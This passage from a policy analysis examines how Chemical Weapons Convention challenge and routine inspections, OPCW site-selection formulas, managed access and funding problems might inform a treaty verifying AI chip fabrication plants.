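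Managed access applies inside the site. The state may cover equipment, switch off computers, remove papers and limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. It can also ask inspectors to pick a certain number of buildings at random instead of seeing them all. It must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it keeps hidden has nothing to do with the accusation. The accuser may send an observer, who can make recommendations to the team but has no vote on its findings. A preliminary report is due within 72 hours of the team's return, and a draft of the final report within 20 days of the end of the inspection.

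### Why nobody has asked for one

In July 2025, OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirmed that no member state had requested a challenge inspection since the treaty came into force. No later request is known.

Defenders of the procedure say the threat of inspection alone discourages cheating. This is hard to test because nobody can count the violations it prevented, and Syria kept an undeclared arsenal while the threat was in force. An accused state may also have five days to clean up before inspectors enter the site, counting the 12 hours' notice. Chemical traces can survive a hurried clean-up, though, and the team can take samples outside the perimeter while it waits.

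Another explanation is political. An accuser may have to reveal how it knows about a site, and if the inspectors find nothing, it embarrasses itself and clears its opponent. The accused state might also answer with a challenge of its own, perhaps against a military base. The United States has accused Iran of breaking the treaty, and Cuba has accused the United States over its base at Guantánamo Bay. None of these accusations led to a challenge.

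The OPCW gives a more practical explanation. It says the drafters designed the procedure for a different security environment, and that over the past decade member states have instead asked for ad hoc missions in Syria, Ukraine, Britain and elsewhere. In many of these cases the host government wanted the team to come, so there was no need to compel access.

Under the same article of the treaty, a government can also take the milder step of asking the Executive Council to obtain an explanation from another member. Benin, Chad and Mauritania did this in 2025 over reports of chemical weapons in Sudan's civil war. France and other countries made a similar request in March 2026, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026).

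The OPCW is also less prepared than the timetable assumes. By May 2025, 51 member states had not said where an inspection team could enter the country, and 107 had not said which radio frequencies it could use. A determined accuser could probably work around these gaps, so they are unlikely to be the main reason.

The hardest case to explain is Syria in April 2018, when the United States, Britain and France fired missiles at sites they linked to its chemical weapons. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) takes up a question from Paul Walker of the environmental group Green Cross International, who asked why Washington didn't request inspectors first if it knew enough to target the sites. Washington may have held back partly because it wanted to act quickly and punish an attack, and partly because it doubted that Syria, which was at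 war and had Russia's protection, would let inspectors work freely.

The explanations that best fit this record are the political risk of requesting an inspection and the availability of easier options. A treaty on AI chips that borrowed challenge inspections, as Scher and colleagues propose, would need some way to reduce that risk. It could, for example, let the inspectorate request a visit itself, or let each member request a few visits a year without implying an accusation.

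### What the Syrian declaration left out

Syria joined the CWC in 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared 26 locations connected with its chemical weapons. The OPCW verified the destruction of everything Syria had declared. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), observers thought the programme was gone by 2016.

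The list was false. OPCW staff had doubted it since 2014 and eventually identified 26 unresolved issues (the same number as the declared locations, by coincidence). OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reported in March that 19 remained open and that more than 100 other locations might have played a part in the programme. While Bashar al-Assad was in power, inspectors could question the declaration and take samples at some sites, but they depended on his government to let them in.

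After his fall in December 2024, former weapons experts talked to the inspectors, and the new government opened sites to them and handed over 34 boxes of documents. In May 2026, OPCW teams found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets at several undeclared locations, AP (2026) reported. Syria has since destroyed 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction there since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026).

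Even a cooperative government can lose evidence. In August 2025, former experts told the OPCW of 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo that might count as chemical weapons. The OPCW asked the Syrian authorities to keep the cylinders where they were, but inspectors couldn't safely visit until late January 2026. By then they were gone. Officials said the cylinders had been removed on 24 December and reportedly destroyed at a local scrapyard, where the inspectors found pieces that may have come from them.

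The Syrian case involved a state weapons programme in a country at war, so it isn't evidence of how honestly chemical companies report. But it shows that inspectors can confirm every item on a list and still miss much of an arsenal. A government that wanted to keep AI chips secret from its rivals would be more like Assad's than like a solvent maker that filed the wrong form by mistake.

The penalty was also mild. Member states suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021, seven years after the first doubts about its declaration, and restored them in July 2026 (AP, 2026).

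### An illustrative declaration for a fab

The table below adapts the chemical forms to two imaginary sites, and all its entries are invented.

| Item | Logic fab | Memory plant |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Name, owner, address, two cleanroom buildings | Name, owner, address, one cleanroom and one stacking building |
| Process class | Leading-edge logic | DRAM, including dies for HBM |
| Monthly wafer starts | 50,000 to 100,000 | 100,000 to 200,000 |
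| EUV scanners | 22, with serial numbers | 5, with serial numbers |
| HBM output | None | 1 to 3 million stacks a quarter |
| Changes expected next year | Three more scanners | One more stacking line |

Declaring wafer starts as a range would do most firms little harm. TSMC already publishes its total wafer shipments every quarter and the share of revenue from each generation of its technology. But ranges this wide would be almost useless for counting AI chips. The logic fab's range spans 50,000 wafers a month, enough for three million dies the size of the H100's. A treaty that capped chip output would need the exact number of AI wafers, reported to the inspectorate, while other governments saw only the range. Inspectors would then have to check that number without learning the yield.

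Declarations would need to give an exact count of scanners because each one adds so much capacity. Unlike a chemical tonnage, this count could be checked against an independent source, since ASML knows where it delivered each machine. The check would be like comparing import and export figures for chemicals, but with far fewer innocent mismatches, because it would cover only a few hundred large machines from one supplier.

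The process class should depend on what a plant can make. If only fabs with EUV scanners had to report, SMIC would not have to declare its production of AI processors on older machines. A wider category, modelled on OCPFs, could cover every plant with the more advanced types of pre-EUV lithography. These plants would declare their location and rough production volume, but not their products.

National totals would reveal more about individual companies than they do for chemicals. TSMC makes nearly all of Taiwan's leading-edge logic wafers, so an exact total for Taiwan would in effect be TSMC's own figure. An exact total for HBM could reveal a large customer's plans. Governments would have to report these totals in ranges as well, or leave them out.

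### What chip makers handed over in 2021

Chip makers have already faced one broad request for this kind of data. In September 2021, during a worldwide chip shortage, the US Commerce Department asked companies throughout the supply chain to fill in a questionnaire by 8 November. The department asked chip makers to report their production technologies, yearly output, inventories, lead times and order backlogs, as well as the three largest customers for each product and each customer's share of its sales.

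The request was voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said her department had other tools if companies did not respond, and officials discussed using the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the government power over industry. The South Korean government complained about the breadth of the request. TSMC said it would not give away customers' secrets.

All the largest chip makers replied. TSMC filed a public form with confidential attachments and said its response contained no data on individual customers. Samsung and SK hynix also held back customer details, and South Korean press reports said that firms could describe buyers by type, such as computer or phone makers. The department received more than 150 replies and in January 2022 published only combined results, including that the typical chip buyer's stock had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five.

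| Information | 2021 request | Illustrative fab declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Production technology | Yes | Yes, as a broad class |
| Output | Yearly, by company | Monthly wafer starts by site, in ranges |
| Machines | Not in detail | Exact number of EUV scanners |
| Customers and their shares | Yes; the leading chip makers withheld names | No |
| Inventory and backlog | Yes | No |
| Checks on site | None | Yes |

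The episode suggests that firms will give a government general production data if it presses them and keeps the details confidential, but will resist naming customers. An AI treaty could probably leave customers' names out of the declaration, although it would still require information on where the finished chips went. But the companies in 2021 were answering a friendly government whose market and machines they depended on, and nobody came to check their answers. Under a treaty, staff from a rival country might read the forms, and reporting the number of scanners at each site would be a new requirement.

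### Could a state hide a leading-edge fab?

A large leading-edge fab would be very difficult to hide. It costs tens of billions of dollars, takes years to build and equip, and employs thousands of people. It draws as much electricity as a small city and needs constant supplies of ultrapure water and special gases. Satellites would probably spot the construction long before the fab made its first wafer. Each EUV scanner weighs over 150 tonnes, travels in about 40 shipping containers, and would be hard to keep running without engineers from its maker, ASML.

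Hiding what goes on inside a known building is easier than hiding the building itself. In 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, warned its members that Huawei was acquiring and building chip plants under other companies' names, according to Bloomberg. If the warning was right, Huawei was hiding its control of plants that anyone could see.

SMIC's first 7-nanometre chips are another example. Outsiders learned of them in July 2022, when TechInsights took apart a bitcoin-mining machine that had been on sale for about a year. The discovery depended on someone being able to buy the machine, so this method would miss secret chips that a state put straight into its own data centres.

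A small secret line could also matter a good deal. At the illustrative speed used earlier, with 20 exposures per wafer, two scanners could handle 9,000 wafers a month. If half the dies on each wafer work, that is 270,000 H100-sized dies a month, or more than three million a year. The line would still need a fab's other machines, but it could fit inside a declared site or be disguised as a research centre.

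The processors would also need memory. An H100 has five working HBM stacks, so three million similar processors would take more than 15 million stacks a year. The state would have to hide a memory plant as well, or divert that many stacks from declared plants. HBM declarations are therefore useful even against a secret logic fab, though a state could use slower memory and accept weaker chips.

These obstacles depend partly on ASML's monopoly, which may not last. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine, although it had not yet produced working chips. If China starts making them in large numbers, ASML's delivery records will no longer show how many EUV machines exist, and inspectors would need declarations from the new manufacturer too.

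A challenge inspection would work better against a hidden fab than against a hidden chemical store. Nobody could dismantle and remove a row of EUV scanners in the five days before inspectors got in, and if the treaty required every leading-edge fab to be declared, one scanner at an undeclared site would prove a violation. But five days would be enough for a declared fab to hide that it had made too many AI chips. Someone could drive the finished wafers away in a van before the team reached the gate, and delete or rewrite the production records before it got inside.

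## Choosing which plants to inspect, and paying for it

Routine inspections don't require an accusation, so the OPCW has to choose which of several thousand declared plants to visit. It reported in March 2026 that it had carried out all 200 industry inspections planned for 2025, in 39 countries.

| Category | Inspections in 2025 | How the OPCW chooses | Limit on visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 11 | By the risk each site poses | No fixed number |
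| Schedule 2 | 49 | By risk, after a first visit to every site | Two a year per site |
| Schedule 3 | 10 | Weighted random draw | Two a year per site, and a limit per country |
| OCPF | 130 | Weighted random draw | Two a year per site, and the same limit per country |

### Risk for some plants, a lottery for others

Inspectors visit every Schedule 2 site above the inspection threshold at least once. How often they return depends on how dangerous the chemical is, the type of site, what the site does with the chemical and what earlier visits found. A site that makes a close precursor of a nerve agent in adaptable equipment is likely to be inspected more often than one that uses up a less toxic chemical in a closed process. The treaty also requires the OPCW to time these visits so that plants can't predict them.

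A computer selects which Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs to inspect. The treaty requires the selection to be random but weighted, partly to spread inspections fairly among countries and partly to reflect what the OPCW knows about each site. For OCPFs, the treaty adds a third factor, proposals from member states. Governments have never agreed on how that would work, so the OPCW leaves it out. In 2023 the OPCW still called its selection method "interim", 16 years after introducing the first version under that label.

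### How the draw works

The OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (2011) sets out the method for OCPFs, which took effect in 2012. The OPCW adjusted it in 2019 to make quick repeat visits rarer. Each site first gets a score, called A15, for its relevance to the treaty:

A15 = N^1.5 × M × G × P × A

| Factor | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Plants on the site that make unlisted organic chemicals | The number of plants |
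| M | Yearly output | 3 for 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes; 1 for less or more |
| G | Type of product | 7 for drugs and pesticides, among others; 3 for most plastics; 1 for simple alcohols, dyes or soap |
| P | Phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine chemistry | 7 if any plant on the site does it; otherwise 1 |
| A | Time since the last inspection | 1 if there was none in the past ten years; otherwise the number of years divided by 10 |

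An imaginary solvent maker with one plant that produces 50,000 tonnes of a simple alcohol a year has a score of 1, because every factor is 1. An imaginary pesticide maker has four plants, one of which makes a phosphorus compound, and a total output of 5,000 tonnes. Its score is 8 × 3 × 7 × 7, or 1,176. Two years after an inspection, its score would be 235. Very large plants get no extra weight for their size, presumably because most of them make a single bulk product in equipment that would be hard to convert.

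The OPCW then sorts each country's uninspected sites by score and divides them into thirds. The top thirds from all countries go into pool A, the middle thirds into pool B and the bottom thirds into pool C. Sites that inspectors have already visited go into pool D. Each year the OPCW reserves some visits for pool D (5 percent until 2011 and 20 percent in 2015, according to OPCW slides). Of the remaining visits, 85 percent go to pool A, 10 percent to pool B and 5 percent to pool C. This gives even the least relevant plants some chance of a visit, which the OPCW wanted as a deterrent.

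Within a pool, a country's chance of a visit has two equal parts. For the first, the country gets one point plus half the square root of the number of sites it has in the pool, so a country with 4 sites gets 2 points and a country with 400 gets 11. On this part, each site in the country with 4 is about 18 times as likely to be chosen. The second part uses the same formula, but with the total of the country's site scores instead of the number of sites. Each site gets an equal share of its country's first part and a share of the second in proportion to its score.

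### Where the caps bite

The treaty limits a country's combined Schedule 3 and OCPF inspections each year to three plus 5 percent of its declared sites in those two categories, up to a maximum of 20. A country reaches the maximum at 340 sites, and each site beyond that lowers the share that can be inspected in a year. Even if all 20 of India's inspections went to its 602 OCPFs, inspectors would need about 30 years to visit each of them once.

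The OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023) assessed the method using a draw of 162 sites for 2022, although that year's budget paid for only 110 visits. Asian countries had 59 percent of the inspectable sites but were due 51 percent of the visits, partly because some countries had reached their caps and the OPCW had moved their surplus visits elsewhere. Chance also affected the allocation, and countries with between 105 and 160 sites were due anything from two to nine visits.

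The draw favoured the more relevant plants. Sites with scores of 100 or more made up 22 percent of the total and were due 40 percent of the visits, though the OPCW's 2011 simulations had predicted 54 percent. The targeting comes almost entirely from sorting sites into pools, since the OPCW found that a higher score made little difference to a site's chances once it was in a pool. A pool A site that scored 1,176 was not much more likely to be drawn than one that scored 55, the pool's median.

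Most countries are also running out of new sites to inspect. Of the 79 states with inspectable sites, three-quarters had few or no uninspected OCPFs left in 2022, and the OPCW expected only four or five to still have many within a few years. Those few are large chemical producers, where the cap of 20 is most likely to apply. Unless governments change the rules, inspectors will increasingly return to plants they have already inspected while hundreds of others remain uninspected.

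### The odds for one plant

At the end of 2007 there were more than 4,560 inspectable OCPFs, and the OPCW had visited 521 of them since 2000. If the number of inspectable sites is about the same today, the 130 visits in 2025 covered about 3 percent of them. The share would be 3.3 percent with 4,000 sites and 2.6 percent with 5,000.

A plant with a 3 percent chance of a visit each year has about a 26 percent chance of at least one visit in ten years and about a 60 percent chance in thirty. The real odds vary a good deal with the plant's country, its score and whether inspectors have been there before.

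A government that misused one ordinary plant for two years would face about a 6 percent chance of a routine inspection, and the inspectors might not notice anything. This is a weak deterrent, although inspectors focus more on the most dangerous chemicals. There are roughly 200 inspectable Schedule 2 sites, so 49 inspections in a year would reach about a quarter of them.

The OPCW plans 210 industry inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027, when it would return to its yearly target from before the pandemic. Even if 169 of those 241 inspections were at OCPFs, the number planned for 2020, yearly coverage of OCPFs would rise only to about 3.7 percent.

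### Thirty fabs instead of thousands of plants

A fab inspectorate would have far fewer places to visit. Scher and Thiergart counted fewer than twenty, and adding plants that stack HBM or package processors might bring the total to about 30, though this number is only illustrative. The International Atomic Energy Agency falls between the two cases. It carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*

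| Inspectorate | Sites | Visits or checks a year | Average per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW, OCPFs only | About 4,560 | 130 | 0.03 |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | Over 1,300 | About 3,000 | About 2.3 |
| Fabs (illustration) | 30 | 210 | 7 |

With 30 sites, the inspectorate could visit all of them instead of drawing lots, and keep only the dates secret. The treaty's caps would have to be dropped, because a limit of two visits per site would allow only 60 a year. The country formula would be even more restrictive. If Taiwan declared ten plants, three plus 5 percent of ten would allow three visits a year across all ten.

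The dates matter because a wafer spends about three months in the fab. Seven evenly spaced visits would come every 52 days, so every wafer would be in the plant during at least one of them, but the plant would soon learn the pattern. If the inspectorate picked seven days a year at random, about one wafer in seven would pass through between visits. As a compromise, it could pick a random day within each 52-day period, which would leave few long gaps. Inspectors could still miss a wafer that is in the plant during a visit, because a fab that starts 50,000 wafers a month has about 150,000 in progress.

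Random choice would still be useful for less advanced plants. Suppose a treaty also covered 200 fabs with older lithography, to catch production like SMIC's. The inspectorate could make five visits a year to each of the 30 leading sites and spread the other 60 over the 200 older ones. Each older plant would have a 30 percent chance of a visit in any given year and a 97 percent chance within ten years. A score like A15 could steer visits towards the plants with the best machines. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would also let unusual data, such as a jump in electricity use or chip exports, trigger some visits automatically, so that no government would have to accuse another.

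### Do frequent visits endanger secrets?

More frequent visits could make each one less intrusive. Once inspectors have recorded the number and position of the EUV scanners, they need only check for changes. A team that returns after 52 days has less than two months of production records to reconcile, compared with twelve months for a yearly team. Inspectors would read much the same records over a year either way, but with frequent visits no single person would need to see all of them.

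Inspectors who visited repeatedly could also notice changes, such as new machines arriving or an area being cleared. From these they could work out when a chip maker was preparing its next process, which a rival would pay to know. Even if each visit had a one in a thousand chance of causing a serious leak (an invented figure), a fab with seven visits a year would have about a 7 percent chance of at least one leak over ten years. The chance of at least one across all 30 sites would be 88 percent. An ordinary chemical plant, at 0.03 visits a year, would have a 0.03 percent chance over the same ten years.

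This calculation treats each visit as a separate risk, which isn't quite right, because the risk depends on the inspector's honesty, and an honest inspector may cause no harm in seventy visits. The number of inspectors and what they are allowed to read probably matter more than how often they visit. The inspectorate could assign a small team to each chip maker, which would prevent anyone from comparing TSMC's plants with Samsung's. But a team that visits the same managers for years may become too trusting.

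Chemical companies are not used to inspections anywhere near this frequent. Most plants go many years without a visit, yet some governments still complained to the OPCW about repeat visits to the same plants. Chip makers would also get little in return, because inspectors would not keep the machines running as the tool makers' engineers do.

### Could an inspectorate hire process engineers?

The OPCW has about 100 inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put OPCW and nuclear inspectors' pay at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with the $500,000 to $3 million that senior engineers can earn at leading AI developers. A fab inspectorate would compete for engineers mainly with chip makers, which generally pay less than AI developers but are catching up. In September 2025 SK hynix agreed to share a tenth of its operating profit with its staff, and the average bonus for that year was more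 than 100 million won (about $70,000). International officials usually pay no national income tax on their salaries, which narrows the gap but probably doesn't close it for the best engineers.

The OPCW also limits most staff to seven years of service, because its members did not want jobs there to become permanent careers. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say the limit already causes a brain drain. In chip making, regular turnover would keep the inspectors' knowledge fresh, since leading-edge processes change every two or three years. But an engineer who left after seven years would naturally look for work at the companies they had inspected or at competitors. A longer limit, with a good pension at the end, would cost more but reduce the temptation to take such jobs.

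Most of the work doesn't need a process engineer. Technicians can count scanners and read serial numbers, and accountants can compare wafer records with shipments. The inspectorate would need process engineers to recognise a disguised production line or judge whether a plant's explanation for missing wafers made sense. A dozen might be enough, and some could be retired. Training would take time. Between October 2025 and March 2026, 53 OPCW inspectors attended courses for a total of 984 days, about 19 days each, and the chemistry they deal with changes far more slowly than chip making.

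The number of staff would depend mostly on whether inspectors made short visits or were stationed at the fabs. A staff the size of the OPCW's could probably manage 210 short visits a year. But several proposals call for permanent monitoring. Under the 1987 missile treaty, the United States kept 30 inspectors beside a single Soviet factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years. Keeping 30 inspectors at each of 30 fabs would take 900 people, nine times the OPCW's inspectorate.

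Those inspectors worked for their own government. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that states inspected each other in 95 percent of the two-party treaties they studied, while treaties among many countries were much more likely to use an international body. If the United States and China made a two-party chip agreement, each could recruit its own engineers and pay them whatever it liked. But those engineers would be inspecting plants in Taiwan and South Korea, whose governments would be unlikely to welcome Chinese state employees in their most valuable factories.

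### When a large member stops paying

An international inspectorate also depends on its members paying their contributions. On 23 November 2026 the OPCW's Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told member states that the organisation was short of a quarter of its €83 million budget for the year. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) attributes the gap largely to missing American payments. Dallafior said she had asked all divisions to pause operational work from 1 December while the OPCW reviewed its plans for 2027, according to TASS (2026).

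She did not name the United States. Greg Koblentz, an American expert on chemical and biological weapons, said the country had paid only 20 percent of its €17 million contribution by October, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). If the United States paid nothing more before the announcement, it still owed about €13.6 million, or two-thirds of the gap.

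Late payments in 2025 forced the OPCW to take €3 million from its reserve, and it narrowly avoided taking more that November. In early October 2026 Dallafior warned that the OPCW might have to cut core activities (Koblentz, *Chemical Security Is National Security*, 2026). By late November the whole €8 million reserve was gone. Germany and Spain gave €1.4 million and €350,000 that month, but they earmarked the money for purposes such as Syria and training, so it could not cover the shortfall in the general budget (Sada Elbalad, *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية قد تعلق أنشطتها في يناير 2027*, 2026).

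News reports have concentrated on Syria, where the pause could delay the destruction of newly found weapons. The pause presumably covers industry inspections too, since Dallafior's request went to every division and inspectors have to travel, but nobody has published how many it would cancel. In 2025 the OPCW carried out 46 industry inspections between its October council meeting and the end of the year, or about four a week. A December without any would therefore cancel roughly a dozen of the 210 inspections planned for 2026.

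The plan for 2027 is in more danger because the OPCW might suspend its activities from 1 January if the money doesn't arrive, according to Sada Elbalad. In March, before the crisis became acute, Dallafior's predecessor, Fernando Arias, had already warned that the 2026 plan might be impossible to complete because of worsening security, higher travel costs and restrictions in several countries.

The treaty gives the OPCW little leverage over a member that pays late. A member loses its vote only when it owes at least as much as its contributions for the previous two full years, so the United States can miss most of one year's payment and still vote on how the organisation spends its money.

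A fab inspectorate financed in the same way would be at least as exposed to late payment. Under the United Nations' scale for dividing its costs, the United States and China together pay more than 40 percent. They would also have the most reason to want inspections to stop at an awkward moment, and either could stop them by paying late, without formally withdrawing from the agreement.

A levy on chips might be safer. At a hypothetical output of five million AI processors a year, a budget the size of the OPCW's would cost less than €17 per processor, a tiny fraction of the price. But governments would have to collect the levy, and they could withhold it too. However it is funded, the inspectorate would need a larger reserve than the OPCW's €8 million, which would cover only about five weeks of the OPCW's budget.

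## How an inspection of a chemical plant runs

Once the OPCW has picked a plant, it notifies the country's National Authority, which phones the company. The visit then follows much the same order everywhere, from a briefing in a meeting room to a signed report. Two official guides for companies describe it in detail. The UK National Authority (UKNA) publishes *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes the *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook*. BIS, which also checks on American machines in Chinese fabs, escorts OPCW inspectors around commercial plants in the United States.

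### Notice, time limits and facility agreements

| Category | Minimum notice | Longest inspection | Facility agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 72 hours for a first visit and 24 hours for later ones, before the team lands in the country | No general limit | Required |
| Schedule 2 | 48 hours before the team reaches the plant | 96 hours | Required within 90 days of the first inspection, unless the OPCW and the government agree to do without one |
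| Schedule 3 | 120 hours before the team reaches the plant | 24 hours | Only if the government asks for one |
| OCPF | 120 hours before the team reaches the plant | 24 hours | Only if the government asks for one |

The treaty's Verification Annex sets these figures, and national rules repeat them. For Schedule 1, UKNA gives only the 24-hour notice, but the Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 1 to Part 716* (2021), which puts the rules into American law, also gives the longer notice for a first visit. Plants with more dangerous chemicals get shorter notice and longer inspections. A solvent maker, for example, gets five days' notice of a one-day inspection. In 2024 governments discussed lengthening the notice periods, according to OPCW (2025).

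The time limit on an inspection doesn't include the company's opening briefing, which can take up to three hours, or the up to 24 hours the team has afterwards to write its findings. The two sides can also agree to extend the inspection. The treaty lets inspectors work through the night, but UKNA says they try to keep to the plant's normal hours. If the 24-hour limit for an OCPF runs without a break, a team that keeps to those hours gets little more than one working day inside. In 2024 an average OCPF inspection took about 8 inspector-days and a Schedule 2 inspection about 18. The 2018 averages were about 10 and 23, going by the totals in OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2018* (2019).

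A facility agreement is a standing arrangement between the OPCW and a government on how to inspect one site. Under the annex, as published by FAS, each agreement follows a model and adds detailed arrangements for the site. For a Schedule 1 site, it also sets how often inspectors visit and how long they stay.

The two sides write the Schedule 2 agreement after the first inspection, when they already know what caused difficulty. A site that wants inspectors to avoid one laboratory, for example, can settle the question once instead of arguing about it at every visit. An OCPF that may go thirty years without another inspection would gain little from an agreement, which is probably why the treaty lets the government decide whether to have one.

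### From the airport to the plant

An inspection team usually has two to four members, or up to six if it plans to take samples. The inspectors travel on United Nations papers and land at an airport the host country has named in advance. They give their escorts the inspection mandate, which is instructions from the OPCW's Director-General listing the site, the inspectors and the aims of the visit. In Britain the escorts then open the team's sealed bags and compare the equipment with an approved list. The host country has 12 hours from landing to get the team to the plant.

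Inspectors arrive knowing little about how the plant makes its products, because the declaration does not cover that. A manager explains it in the pre-inspection briefing, along with the site's history and layout, which products the company declared and where it makes them, which other listed chemicals it keeps, and the safety rules. UKNA says an hour is usually enough for the briefing, and advises companies to raise any worries about trade secrets during it.

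BIS suggests that companies also use the briefing to propose how inspectors could check the declaration. This saves time, and most plants know best where their own records are. The team still draws up its own inspection plan, which lists the areas it wants to see and in what order, because inspectors who accepted the company's proposal would look only where the company pointed them. The team discusses the plan with the escorts and the company, and can change it during the visit, though UKNA says this very rarely happens.

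Inspectors often take a quick tour of the entire declared site before the detailed work begins, including plants that make nothing relevant to the treaty. Americans call this a "windshield" tour because the group may stay in a vehicle. The team may skip the tour if the site is simple, or split into two groups if it is large.

### What inspectors look at

Inspectors spend most of their time in the declared plants, but they also ask to see places where unusual activity might leave signs, such as pilot plants, disused buildings, waste treatment areas, warehouses, laboratories and the first-aid room. They don't operate equipment, but they can watch staff measure stock or take a sample.

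Inspectors note the number and size of the reactors, the temperatures and pressures they run at, and whether the equipment makes one product or many. They pay attention to glass linings and corrosion-resistant nickel alloys, because several routes to nerve agents involve very corrosive chemicals. None of these details alone proves a violation, since lawful plants use the same equipment.

Much of a well-run chemical plant can look suspicious. BIS's *Lessons learned from industry inspections* lists features that companies should be ready to explain, including armed guards, gas alarms, decontamination equipment, emergency shelters, blast protection and medical staff trained to treat exposure to weapon agents. BIS notes that many of these are routine or compulsory in the United States. A phosgene plant has gas alarms to protect its staff, but an alarm for a gas that none of the site's products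 involve would be harder to explain.

After the walk, the team reviews the documents behind the declaration. For Schedule 1 and 2 sites it checks the three previous calendar years and the current one to date, and for the other categories only the previous year and the current one. It compares production, purchase and sales records with the declared quantities, and checks permits or tax documents to confirm who owns the site. Sampling is rare, and only six of the 200 industry inspections in 2024 included it.

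### Who writes the report, and who can change it

The inspectors draft their preliminary findings at the plant. The standard form for an OCPF, which UKNA reprints, has one column for what the company declared and another for what the inspectors verified. Its annexes list every building the inspectors entered and every person they interviewed. The escorts and the company check the draft for mistakes and for secrets it doesn't need to include. The leaders of the inspection team and the escort team then sign it, and the escorts make sure the inspectors take no documents without the company's consent.

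Back in The Hague, the team leader reviews the findings with supervisors, who may ask for changes. The final report usually reaches the government within about two weeks. The government can add comments before the report goes to the Director-General, which must happen within 30 days after the inspection ends. The company also gets a copy, but BIS stresses that inspectors do not pass or fail a plant.

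### Managed access, step by step

Managed access begins before the inspectors arrive, when the company decides what it wants to protect. In the United States, the company alone is responsible for identifying its trade secrets. BIS will protect those that are irrelevant to the inspection, but only if the company has identified them. If an engineer forgets to mention a new catalyst, for example, the company can't rely on the escorts to notice it.

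The escorts and the company then choose how to protect each item. The American and British guides recommend several steps that are also allowed in a challenge inspection, such as covering equipment and displays, logging off computers and removing sensitive papers. Between them, they add:

- blacking out unrelated information in records
- planning a route that avoids sensitive areas
- admitting only one or two inspectors to a sensitive area
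- letting inspectors read documents on site but not keep them
- letting inspectors choose a sample instead of seeing everything

BIS also suggests leaving a sensitive machine in place and arranging the tour to avoid drawing attention to it. This protects the machine without a cover that would invite questions, but the inspectors may never know that the company kept something from them. UKNA is more cautious about managed access in general and tells companies to use it sparingly, because routine use would make inspectors suspicious and lead to more requests for information.

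Inspectors who aren't allowed to see something can ask for another way to answer the same question. Suppose a company has covered a control screen that shows the temperatures of a patented reaction, and the inspectors want to know which chemical the reactor is making. The company could show them the product's safety sheet and that day's batch record with the temperatures blacked out. The inspectors would learn the chemical's name and the amount made, and the company's method would stay secret. Under UKNA's guidance, a company that hides something must still show that the plant complies with the treaty.

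UKNA gives an example of managed access in which a company doesn't want inspectors to read all its files. The company lets them choose one filing cabinet, or a selection of documents, and may redact unrelated secrets. UKNA calls this random selective access. It works because the company doesn't know beforehand which files the inspectors will pick.

Checking a random sample of records works better when a company has more to hide. If inspectors open four of 20 cabinets at random and only one contains evidence of banned work, they have a 20 percent chance of opening it. If the evidence is spread across five cabinets, the chance of opening at least one of them is about 72 percent. Letting the company black out details weakens the check, because a company that can black out a temperature can also black out the name of a chemical. The inspectors and the company would need to agree on which details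 must stay visible before anyone picks a cabinet.

If the inspectors and escorts can't agree, the escorts' decision stands for the moment. In the United States, the escort team's leader judges whether a request is reasonable and within the inspection's scope. The inspectors can't force entry, but they can record the dispute in their preliminary findings under "pending issues", along with what each side proposed. The inspection team's leader may tell the escorts how serious the problem looks, but staff in The Hague decide its official grade while preparing the final report.

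The most serious grade is an "uncertainty". It can mean that the inspectors didn't see enough to rule out the production of Schedule 1 chemicals, or that missing records kept them from accounting for a listed chemical. It suggests to every other member state that the country may be breaking the treaty. This gives the escorts a reason to press a company that is hiding too much, since its secrecy would damage the government's reputation. A British company that refuses access or fails to keep proper records can also face prosecution.

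### The escorts' two jobs

A British escort team usually consists of two government officials and a technical adviser from Porton Down, the defence laboratory that studies chemical weapons. The officials must meet the inspectors' legitimate requests while keeping them within the treaty's limits. They know the routine far better than the companies do, because Britain receives about ten inspections a year and a manager at an OCPF may see only one in a career.

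The escorts therefore do much of their work before the inspectors land. UKNA visits newly declared Schedule 2 plants, and Schedule 3 plants that have passed the inspection threshold, to explain the process. If the company asks, BIS will send a team ahead to help with the briefing, the records and the inspection plan. Singapore's National Authority also visits the plant beforehand, according to Singapore Customs' *Notification Period*.

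A recurring problem in the United States is establishing where the site ends. Inspectors can ask for access to the whole declared site, but several companies may share a chemical complex, with a single fence, laboratory and waste plant. BIS tells companies to go by who runs the plants, meaning who sets the budget and plans production, which isn't always the owner. A company that declares only part of a complex should give that part its own name and have documents to support the boundary. Otherwise the inspectors may arrive expecting to see the whole complex and spend the first hours arguing about the boundary.

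UKNA recommends that companies name one person to deal with the inspection, check the declaration against the records in advance, and have staff available who can explain each process. The inspectors need a room they can lock and seal overnight. UKNA also asks companies to provide lunch, because the team finishes sooner if it stays on site.

This preparation makes inspections quicker and protects honest companies from misunderstandings, but it would help a dishonest government just as much. The escorts work for the country under inspection, so if its government were misusing a plant, the people helping the manager rehearse the briefing would be working for the violator.

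### What the inspections have found

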